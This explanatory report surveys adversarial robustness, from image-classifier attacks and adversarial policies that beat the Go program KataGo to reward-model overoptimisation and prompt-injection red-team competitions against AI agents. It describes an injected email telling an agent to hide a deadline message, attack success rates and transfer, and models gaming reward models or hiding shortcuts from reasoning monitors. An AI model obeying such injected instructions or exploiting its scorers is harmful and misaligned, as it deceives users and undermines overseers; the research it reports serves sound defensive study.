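Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. They measured the distance between images with different labels in four standard collections. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, even the two most similar training images from different classes had a pixel value that differed by 0.212, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in experiments typically shift each value by at most 0.031. The other collections also had wide gaps, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

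If the classes are all at least 2r apart, a classifier that is accurate and robust to shifts smaller than r must exist. One example is a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class. An attacker who shifts an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so the answer stays the same. The task that Tsipras and colleagues built has no gap between its classes, because its bell curves overlap.

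The two results are compatible because some data force a trade-off, while common image collections probably don't. But using the nearest-class rule would require every possible picture of a cat, and Yang and colleagues had no practical way to find a classifier as good as the one they proved to exist. On CIFAR-10, their most robust training method got 84.7% of ordinary images right, against 93.9% for ordinary training, and failed on nearly half of the attacked ones. They attributed these results to the training methods of the time. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites earlier proofs that robust training can require far more data than ordinary training, and in some cases more computation.

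### What a fooled network has learned

Even if a robust classifier exists, ordinary training may produce a different one that relies on fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) found that real images contain many such patterns. The paper defines a feature as any number g(x) calculated from an image x. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the right answer y, meaning E[y · g(x)] > 0. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker's small changes to the image can destroy or reverse that correlation. The weak features in the artificial task are an example.

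In their main experiment, which Buckner cites, networks learned from adversarial images alone. The researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked a class at random, altered the image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that looked to anyone like a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly. Guessing would get 10%, and a network trained on the correct labels got 95.3%. In a harsher version, they gave every image in a given class the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see in the pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right.

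The alterations must have contained real information about what cats look like, because the second network learned to recognise cats from them. This weakens the argument that a network has learned nothing if an invisible change can fool it. Buckner suggests that people may miss this kind of information because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they can't take in patterns spread across a whole picture. Suppose a machine identifies wines by a trace chemical that nobody can taste, and it is right about every genuine bottle. A fraudster can fool it by adding the chemical to cheap wine, but the machine has still learned something true about wine. That doesn't make it safer to use, since a merchant who relies on it loses the same amount of money on the fake wine whatever the machine has learned.

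Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, looked for these by retraining each attacked network four times from different random starting points. If an altered image also changed the retrained networks' answers, the alteration probably involved a real pattern in the data. If it fooled only the original network, they called it an adversarial bug. Many of the smallest successful alterations were bugs, while larger ones mostly involved real patterns. Randomly flipping, cropping or recolouring a bug image restored the right answer about 86% of the time. A bug reveals little about what networks learn from data and is of little use to an attacker without a copy of the network.

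Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change many features slightly at once so that the interference adds up. In a toy network with 100 features and 20 internal units, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of training on attacked inputs, and they found indirect signs that it reduced overlap there too. They say that researchers have not agreed on why adversarial examples exist.

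*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that models trained against attacks systematically drop non-robust features, and suggests this is because each one gives an attacker another way to cause errors. If that is right, robustness could reduce accuracy by leaving less room for useful features.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a network must be much larger to fit its training data robustly than just to fit it. A classifier can fit n training examples, including ones with wrong labels, using roughly n parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. To also keep typical inputs far from the point where its answer changes, it needs on the order of n × d parameters, where d is how many numbers describe each input. For a million images of 1,000 numbers each,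 that is a billion parameters instead of a million, leaving constants aside. Even that size may not be enough to protect every input, because the theorem is about the average distance to a changed answer. A network with a large average distance could still have some inputs where a tiny change flips the answer.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) gives the most encouraging of the recent results. It compares the most accurate possible classifier with the one that does best against an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε. If the classifiers can draw any boundary between two classes, their boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. Making the most accurate classifier robust to a weak attacker therefore requires only a small change to its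 boundary.

This result concerns the distance between boundaries, not error rates. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because Morris and colleagues assume that the data vary continuously, while the strong feature in the artificial task jumps between +1 and −1. Morris and colleagues describe that theorem as being about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers. With ε at 0.1 and only 100 numbers per input, the guarantee that Morris and colleagues give for finite data would require more than 10^150 examples, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

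*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. In some cases, training against attacks lowers ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, but in others it doesn't lower accuracy at all.

Some theorems go further and prove that, under certain conditions, adversarial examples are inevitable for any classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such theorem about images described by n numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a class is nowhere more than ten times as dense as it would be if spread evenly over all possible images, and the classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to that class. Then at least 93% of the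 images in the class are either already misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image that the classifier labels differently. If n is a million, a distance of 1 is a typical change of only 0.001 per number.

Real classes are far more concentrated than the theorem assumes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the share of possible images these classes occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. But when the researchers attacked networks on the same pictures at different resolutions, higher resolution consistently made the attacks easier, as predicted. They leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the design of the networks.

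### From simple models to large ones

A theorem about a toy task can refute a general guarantee, because one counterexample is enough. The boiler program and the task that Tsipras and colleagues built are both counterexamples to the claim that high average accuracy always limits the damage an attacker can do. Proving such a limit would require further assumptions about the data, the attacker or the training. These results support the premise that a system can be capable without being reliable in the worst case, and they assume nothing about what the system understands. But they don't show how large the gap is in GPT-5.4, or that robustness will always lag behind capability. The proof by Yang and colleagues also doesn't show that any network in use has closed the gap.

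Chatbots are harder to analyse because the terms in the formula for adversarial risk are difficult to define. The attacker's options include anything a person could type. Carlini points out that nobody knows how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. He could tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier worked, but he didn't think anyone could do the same for a language model. Chatbots might still turn out to be easier to defend than image classifiers, since text gives an attacker fewer possible inputs than a million continuous pixel values.

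## Experiments that train an attacker against a fixed system

Failure is easier to define in the board game Go than for a chatbot, because the rules determine who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public and played far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it.

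Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. An attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass, not make invisible changes to the board. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the system's whole task is to cope with a hostile opponent. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and an idealised form of such training provably converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It also searches ahead before each move, which can correct errors in its initial choice of move. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the weaknesses that the attack revealed.

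### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo did not learn during the experiment. The attacking program started from random settings and learned from its games against KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to copy it. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues let it run that network on any position, but not read the numbers inside. An untrained attacker would have lost every game against the finished KataGo, so they had it play an early, weaker version first. Each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold, they switched it to a later version or let KataGo search more.

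Training the first attacker took 20 days of computation on one graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule about when to pass.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation, the equivalent of six years on one chip. This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

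The ring attack won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker examined only 600 positions per move. Its win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, to 82% of 50 games when KataGo examined a million positions per move and 72% of 50 when it examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

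The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. If it had simply been a stronger player than KataGo, its wins would have been evidence of its greater capability and would have revealed little about KataGo's robustness.

Without any further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

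### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

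Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after the developer had more than doubled the amount of special training. The original attacker won no games at first, but further training raised its win rate to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence had. Another attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones needlessly, without using rings. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but won less often when KataGo searched more deeply.

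In each of nine rounds, the researchers also trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final program lost only a few percent of its games against attackers used in its training. The researchers then trained a new attacker without using the intermediate versions, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final program. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the repeated training had given KataGo some protection.

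KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges a group of stones by a local rule that breaks down on large groups. As their last defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore built a Go program on a transformer, which doesn't have to work outwards from small patches of the board. It played at the level of top humans but was still vulnerable to ring attacks. When each defended program examined 65,536 positions per move, attackers won 56% of games against the one with special training, 42% against the one from the arms race and 78% against the transformer.

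People can barely tell the ring attacks apart, and a novice can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the programs seemed to need separate training for each variant. Even so, finding new attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Language models may also generalise better from such training, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that training against an automated attacker steadily improved a model's robustness on tests it wasn't trained on.

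### What the Go result covers

These games are the clearest evidence that a very capable system can still be unreliable in the worst case. Nobody disputes that KataGo is extremely good at Go, and losing is a failure on any definition. The win rates are the same whether or not KataGo "understands" the game. Every move was legal, so the games avoid the objection that an altered photograph is an unfair test. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved can't explain the losses, because their classifier had to give up ordinary accuracy to become robust, whereas perfect play in Go would be both as strong and as robust as possible.

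Results from a single program don't show how common such gaps are, and the Go programs that lost had all learned in much the same way. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the gaps, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better.

The attackers could also play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, which a criminal might not be able to do with other systems. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for suspicious use and change the model, but it can't do this for a model that people have downloaded. Few attackers could afford 14% of the computation used to train a leading language model. But later Go attacks needed a smaller share, and once the ring attack was public, a good player could use it without any computation.

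### Training as a search for a scorer's errors

AI companies routinely train one model against another that stays fixed, with unlimited attempts. To make a chatbot more helpful, a company asks people to compare pairs of answers and trains a reward model to predict which answer they will prefer. The chatbot then writes many more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody intends to fool the reward model, but the training program can't distinguish good answers from overrated ones. This makes it an optimizing adversary that searches for the reward model's errors along with good answers.

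*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained on those scores kept apologising, and the training collapsed.

Random errors in the score would not by themselves make the answers worse. Suppose the score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then quality improves about half as fast as the score, but it keeps improving. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as training goes on. This can happen when the chatbot starts to write answers unlike any that people compared. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

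In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a language model against a reward model affects the true reward. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They measured optimisation by a distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the model's answers have changed since the start. The true reward is zero before optimisation begins.

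One way to optimise is best-of-n selection, in which the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. For this method they found

true reward = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, they found

true reward = d(α − β log d).

Here α is the strength of the initial improvement and β is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.1, best-of-n selection gives a true reward of d − 0.1d². This peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero when d = 10, where the answers are no better than before optimisation. At larger d they are worse, but a developer who looked only at the reward model's score could see it rise the whole way.

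Those values of α and β are illustrative. With best-of-n selection, *d* grows so slowly that reaching 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question. Gao and colleagues sampled up to 60,000, which gives a distance of about 3.2. They had chosen the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results for larger samples well. They also found that β fell smoothly as reward models got larger, which they interpret as an improvement in robustness. So in this setting, capability and robustness improved together, although the gap remained.

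### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have found the same problem in newer systems. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, its average score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 50% to 33%. By the end, its accuracy on a larger set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and its answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

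An imperfect scorer doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a scorer which overrates every answer by the same amount will choose the same answers as a perfect scorer. An assessor therefore needs to know which answers a reward model overrates, and the model's average error doesn't reveal that.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that they do better on ordinary tests than reward models that answer at once, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when another model trains against them, so the scorer itself has a capability–robustness gap. A written marking scheme doesn't solve the problem either. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when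 a language model does the marking, its preference for things like long or flattering answers directly affects the reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to satisfy the literal criteria of such a scheme while the overall quality of their answers falls.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models exploit a scorer faster. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same distance for two sizes of language model. But in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), larger models trained against a reasoning scorer reached a higher peak in quality and declined sooner. A model with 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and one with 4 billion at around step 320, while two smaller ones peaked near the end of the experiment. The study measured quality with another learned model and did not identify the cause of the earlier decline.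 If the pattern holds, a scorer that was safe to use with one generation of models may fail earlier in training with the next.

More human judgements help, but with steeply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. They proved, for a simplified model of the problem, that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and their experiments fit this well. By that formula, doubling the improvement achievable with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The distance *d* that a developer can safely cover grows just as slowly.

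All these experiments used ordinary training, which finds a scorer's errors only as a by-product. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for errors on purpose by training a language model to write answers that a target reward model would score highly and another reward model would score badly. They attacked three leading reward models and had people judge 50 pairs of answers for each. People disagreed with the target's preference in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs. Some of the answers that the targets preferred contained gibberish. Ordinary training is evidently a much weaker attack, since people disagreed in only 18% to 24% of pairs when the researchers ran it for three times as long as was best.

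Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the reward model's training data, labelled as bad, and attacked again. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked, even though they had retrained the attacker each time. Ordinary training could then run two to three times as long before quality fell. None of the Go defences did this well, but the attack finds only errors on which two reward models disagree, so it would miss any that they share.

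### Helper models and the case for retraining

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that such weaknesses threaten most plans for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. These plans usually rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train a more powerful main system or check its behaviour. If the main system can exploit its helpers, the plan may fail even when they do well on ordinary inputs. The FAR.AI researchers worry more about vulnerable helpers than about a vulnerable main system, because a well-intentioned main system that someone can trick is not necessarily dangerous.

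They judge the danger by whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether its training pushes it to do so. They rate the risk as high for reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, because training rewards the main system for getting the helper's approval. They rate it as low to medium for systems that only imitate examples and for tools that inspect a finished model. But developers can also create pressure to fool an inspection tool, for example if they keep changing the training until the tool stops raising alarms. Checking a model by reading its written reasoning could fail in a similar way. If training penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts, it might stop mentioning them but still take them.

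A defender of the usual method can accept that every reward model is vulnerable but argue that this matters little. A reward model only has to be right about the answers the chatbot currently gives, and developers can collect new human judgements and retrain it before the chatbot moves too far. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, training the chatbot against one reward model to a distance of 10 gains nothing. Using two in turn, each for a distance of 5, gains 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. Gao and colleagues made a similar calculation for reinforcement learning, assuming that each new reward model is as good as the last. On this view, poor robustness mainly means that developers must pay for more human judgements. They have a commercial reason to do so, because a chatbot that exploits its reward model's errors is a worse product.

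*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. With a single reward model, heavy optimisation left the answers worse than at the start. After four rounds of retraining, the true reward stayed positive even when the chatbot had moved far from its original state. The best method kept all the old comparisons and restarted the chatbot from that original state each round. Restarting mattered because a chatbot that had learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover when training continued with a better one. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

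So retraining works, at least on this scale. The disagreement is over how much retraining more powerful systems will need. Developers may need few human corrections if each one removes a whole class of errors, but far more than people can provide if each removes only one variant, as happened with the ring attacks in Go. The FAR.AI researchers see a significant risk that a system will exploit its reward model faster than people can correct it, or learn to fool the people as well. The formula from Aouad and colleagues seems to support them, but it assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. Retraining uses comparisons of the chatbot's latest answers, so it may need fewer.

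Training the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the quality of answers still rose and then fell, following the same formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

Retraining in time also requires knowing when the true reward is about to peak. Gao, Wolf and their colleagues could see the peak because a larger model supplied the true reward. A company has only the reward model's score and the human judgements it pays for, and those judgements become less reliable as the work gets harder for people to check.

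## Red-team tests of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It may sort someone's email, browse the web or edit code, all of which require it to read material that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence of words and has to determine which parts to follow.

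Suppose a user asks an AI agent to check for urgent emails. One of the emails is an advertisement that contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent obeys, the user gets a reassuring summary and misses the deadline. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario to explain a public competition in red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

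In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it. A program checked the action, here whether the agent had marked the deadline message as read, and a language model checked the concealment by scoring the agent's reply to the user. The published success rates are therefore lower than the rates at which attackers got agents to take the harmful action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the conditions on its reply in only about half of those, so Dziemian and colleagues report a success rate of 8.5%.

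### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the competition over three weeks in late 2025, with help from several AI companies and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. Prizes totaled $40,000. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that participants would not target a particular company.

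Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants could try as often as they liked, and they made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. They found at least one successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes on each model kept accumulating roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign of levelling off.

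Successful attacks often worked on other models too. When the researchers re-ran 2,679 of them, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company therefore can't assume that its model is safe just because nobody has targeted it.

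Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess at both. But the rates are an upper bound only for attackers no more skilled than these participants, and a later experiment with an automated attacker found far more weaknesses in one of the same models.

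### Similar capability, different robustness

Dziemian and colleagues also used the competition to test whether more capable models resist attacks better. They compared the rate at which attacks on each model succeeded with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31. Squaring this gives about 0.1, so differences in capability would account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. With only 13 models, a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance.

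Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Capability seemed to help more among one company's models. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, and say this agrees with an earlier Gray Swan competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The comparison is flawed because most of the models ran without extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it.

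By the summer of 2026, the pattern no longer held among Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 on many capability tests. Anthropic tested both as web-browsing agents, with their usual safeguards switched off and ten attack attempts allowed in each of 129 scenarios. Attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than either, had the lowest rate of the three, at 0.93%.

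These differences are the best evidence in the red-team tests for premise 3, that capability and robustness need separate forecasts. Estimating the robustness of Opus 5 from that of Mythos 5, an equally capable model, would have given an answer wrong by a factor of eight. The gap between the two was smaller in September, when Anthropic used a revised set of 110 scenarios and sent some requests to older models. Attacks then succeeded in 6.0% of attempts on Fable 5, the publicly available form of Mythos 5, and 2.1% on Opus 5. Sonnet 5 was still more robust than both, at 0.28%.

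These models may all be getting both more capable and more robust over time, but an assessor needs a closer connection between the two than that. Capability scores could correctly predict that next year's models will be harder to attack than this year's and still be almost useless for choosing between two models on sale now.

### What 15 attempts add

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five further rounds of Gray Swan's competition between the start of 2026 and August. Gray Swan also collects attacks that worked on several models and re-runs them on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts, based on a collection of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios.

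The chances were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% for Fable 5.1, and 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, 9.2% of attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% succeeded against most of the others. Anthropic published these figures about its own products, but Gray Swan ran the tests. During the test, Claude models had no safeguards designed for prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had some.

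The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, overestimates most of these results. In the July version of the test, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt. If attempts were independent, this would rise to 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. For Fable 5, the one-attempt rate was 0.6%, and the formula predicts 8.6% within 15 attempts, compared with a measured 6.5%. This is probably because some targets are much harder than others, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for harmful requests.

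Fable 5.1's measured rates match the formula. Anthropic counted five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, which gives 0.7% for 10 attempts and 1.0% for 15, both as measured. Fable 5.1 looks like another example only if the single-attempt rate is rounded to 0.1%, which would give 1.5% for 15 attempts. With only five successes, the match is weak evidence that attempts on Fable 5.1 are independent.

The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, is even less accurate for longer attacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, reported tests on an agent that operates a computer by viewing the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 86% within ten attempts and almost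 100% within 200. About a fifth of the targets resisted all 200 attempts, which is encouraging, but a company using the agent would still be vulnerable to most persistent attackers.

### How Opus 5 got worse without changing

An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5 in July and a 4.8% chance in September.

The main change was probably in the attacks. The July test had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and Gray Swan then added nine scenarios and about 670 attacks from newer competitions. But Anthropic also changed the conditions in September by requiring testers to leave on the filters that detect requests about dangerous subjects such as hacking. When these filters block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 5 in July, at 5.5% within 15 attempts, so its answers could have raised Opus 5's rate.

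Anthropic says that handing requests to older models did not reduce robustness on this test. Its figures for Fable 5 support this, because attacks succeeded slightly less often when the older model answered. The attack success rate for Fable 5's underlying model also rose from 2.6% in July to 6.5% in September, nearly the same proportional increase as for Opus 5. New attacks therefore seem to explain the increase better than the filters do, though Anthropic gives no separate figures for Opus 5.

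An attack success rate on a fixed test depends on both the model and the test's attacks, which go out of date. On the same attacks, Fable 5.1 was almost five times as robust as Opus 5. Comparing July's 2.0% for Opus 5 with September's 1.0% for Fable 5.1 would suggest that robustness had only doubled in six weeks, because the test had changed. To measure a trend, assessors have to rerun the old models whenever the test changes.

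Collections of attacks can also become too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting results on a test drawn from the earlier competition because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The scores didn't show whether the newest model was better than the one before, or how either would handle attacks outside the test.

### When the attacker adapts

An adaptive test lets the attacker learn from each failure. Gray Swan's program for this, Shade, improves its attacks through search, training and ideas from human testers. For tests on coding agents, Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then used it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For Anthropic's September report, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks.

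The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with the models' extended reasoning switched on. The last column shows the results with probes added, which inspect what the agent is about to read and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
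| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

In the first two columns, the same Opus 5 model had a failure rate of 2.7% against the older attacker and 90.9% against the stronger one, which broke it in all 40 scenarios. The older attacker's results also ranked the models misleadingly, with Opus 5 as the second most robust of the four, although it was the least robust against the stronger attacker.

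Anthropic regards the stronger test as highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. A criminal would not normally know which task an agent was doing, and 200 attempts might attract attention. Anthropic still considers the test a useful stress test and plans to make it the main one for coding. The objection is reasonable for the absolute rates, but anyone can buy a popular coding agent, so an attacker can set up typical tasks and practise in private before attacking a victim.

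In the stronger test, Fable 5.1's filters sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were on that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. So the filters, which Anthropic added to avoid helping hackers, seem to have exposed users to injection attacks. Fable 5.1's own result is impressive, but the filters diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, which may have included the most dangerous injections. We don't know how Fable 5.1 would have handled those.

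Computer-use agents did far better. Shade succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, across two of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in five attempts against Opus 5, all in one scenario. These figures are much lower than those for Opus 4.6 at the start of the year. However, Anthropic reports no results from a stronger attacker in this setting, and a stronger attacker made a large difference in the coding tests.

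Other defences that looked equally good have failed against more thorough attacks. Dziemian and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) for the finding that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 0%. That project included a competition in which people attacked ten models and five defences for a first prize of $8,000. Their task was harder than that of the automated attacks, because the agent had to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's.

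### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained with reinforcement learning against the agent in its web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI described a new attacker, *GPT-Red*, which took about as much computation as some of the company's largest post-training runs, the training that follows a model's initial learning from text.

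OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, much as KataGo learned Go, but the two sides had different roles. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defending model fail, for instance by getting it to follow an injected instruction. The defending models earned a reward when they resisted the attack and still completed the user's task. Without the task requirement, a model could become very robust by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

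OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios from the Dziemian competition, which it had not used in training. Human red-teamers had successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red did so in 84%. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of attempts on either side, so GPT-Red may have done better partly because it made more of them. Even so, the human result was far below what an attacker could achieve.

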